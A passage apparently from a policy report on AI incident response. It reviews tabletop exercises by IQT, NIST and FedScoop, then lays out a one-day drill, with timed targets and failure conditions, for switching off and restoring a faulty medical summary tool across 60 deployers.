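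In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies, runs discussion exercises about AI failures, including ones that don't involve an attack. In one scenario from IQT (2026), a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos, after analysts have used it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. As with the payment agent, switching off the tool would not undo what had already happened, so staff would have to find everyone who relied on the result and tell them it might be wrong. IQT finds that, in general, few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures.

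More exercises are likely, as MeriTalk reports that NIST plans a community of organisations that could hold discussion exercises and use them to decide which guidance to write first. Participants at NIST's workshop warned that agents may fail faster than people can react. An exercise can test this only if someone times the decisions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. An exercise with all three would be a quick way to find out where they disagree.

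FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, an opinion article on cybersecurity, recommends that partners agree on what counts as success before an exercise begins. It describes an exercise in which staff detect an intruder, but the analyst doesn't know who may disable the stolen account, and the warning to a federal partner lacks the technical details needed to act. Without agreed criteria, one team might count that as a success because staff detected the intruder.

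### A one-day drill

The drill below uses the allergy fault. It involves the developer, a cloud provider, two software vendors, a health regulator and 60 deployers, of which 15 run their own copies and 20 have critical uses. They all use test systems and invented patients, so a mistake cannot hurt anyone. The times are starting points, and organisers should adjust them to how much harm an hour's delay would cause.

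| Step | What happens | Target | Result that shows failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | At 08:00 the developer receives a doctor's report of missing allergies | Someone orders summaries off by 08:30 | Nobody knows who may decide |
| Notice | At 08:30 the developer sends a signed notice, marked as a drill | A person replies from every critical deployer by 09:00 and from 90% of all deployers by 09:30 | A critical deployer has not replied by 09:30 |
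| Uptake | Deployers switch off summaries, and testers send invented records | Summaries are off at every critical deployer by 09:30 and at 90% of all deployers by 10:30 | A critical deployer's tool still answers after 09:30, or any deployer falsely confirms that it is off |
| Fallback | Doctors at critical deployers work from full records until 13:00 | They start within 30 minutes of the switch-off and find every planted allergy | They miss an allergy, or urgent patients wait longer than the hospital's limit |
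| First restart decision | At 13:00 organisers supply a patch that fails one of 20 test records | The signatories reject it by 14:00 | They approve it |
| Restart | At 14:30 organisers supply a sound patch | By 16:00 the signatories approve it, and every critical deployer has either tested and restored the tool or chosen to wait | A deployer restores the tool without testing it, or never hears that it may |

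Organisers should add surprises to the rehearsal. They could tell one hospital that its main contact is on leave, and tell a vendor that its backup model has no spare capacity. During the morning, they could send a forged notice asking deployers to install a file. If anyone installs it, the plan has failed, because an attacker could use the same trick in a real emergency to take over that deployer's systems.

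Other shortfalls are less serious. If 85% of deployers switch off by 10:30 instead of 90%, and the late ones only use the tool for newsletters, the developer needs to fix its contact list. But if 59 of 60 switch off and the last is an intensive care ward, the plan has failed despite an uptake of 98%. Organisers should write down these failure conditions beforehand, because everyone involved will have a reason to call the day a success afterwards.

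If all 60 deployers in a drill succeeded, that would support a failure rate below 5%, but only if organisers had chosen them at random from the register. Volunteers are probably better prepared, and a drill announced for a weekday morning makes the plan look better than a night drill would. On another date, organisers could phone a random sample of night contacts at 03:00 and record how many answer and know how to switch the tool off. The calls take a few hours and disturb no services.

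At the end of the rehearsal day, the organisers should turn each delay into a task with a named owner and a deadline, as FedScoop recommends. They should then repeat the steps that failed, ideally within a month.
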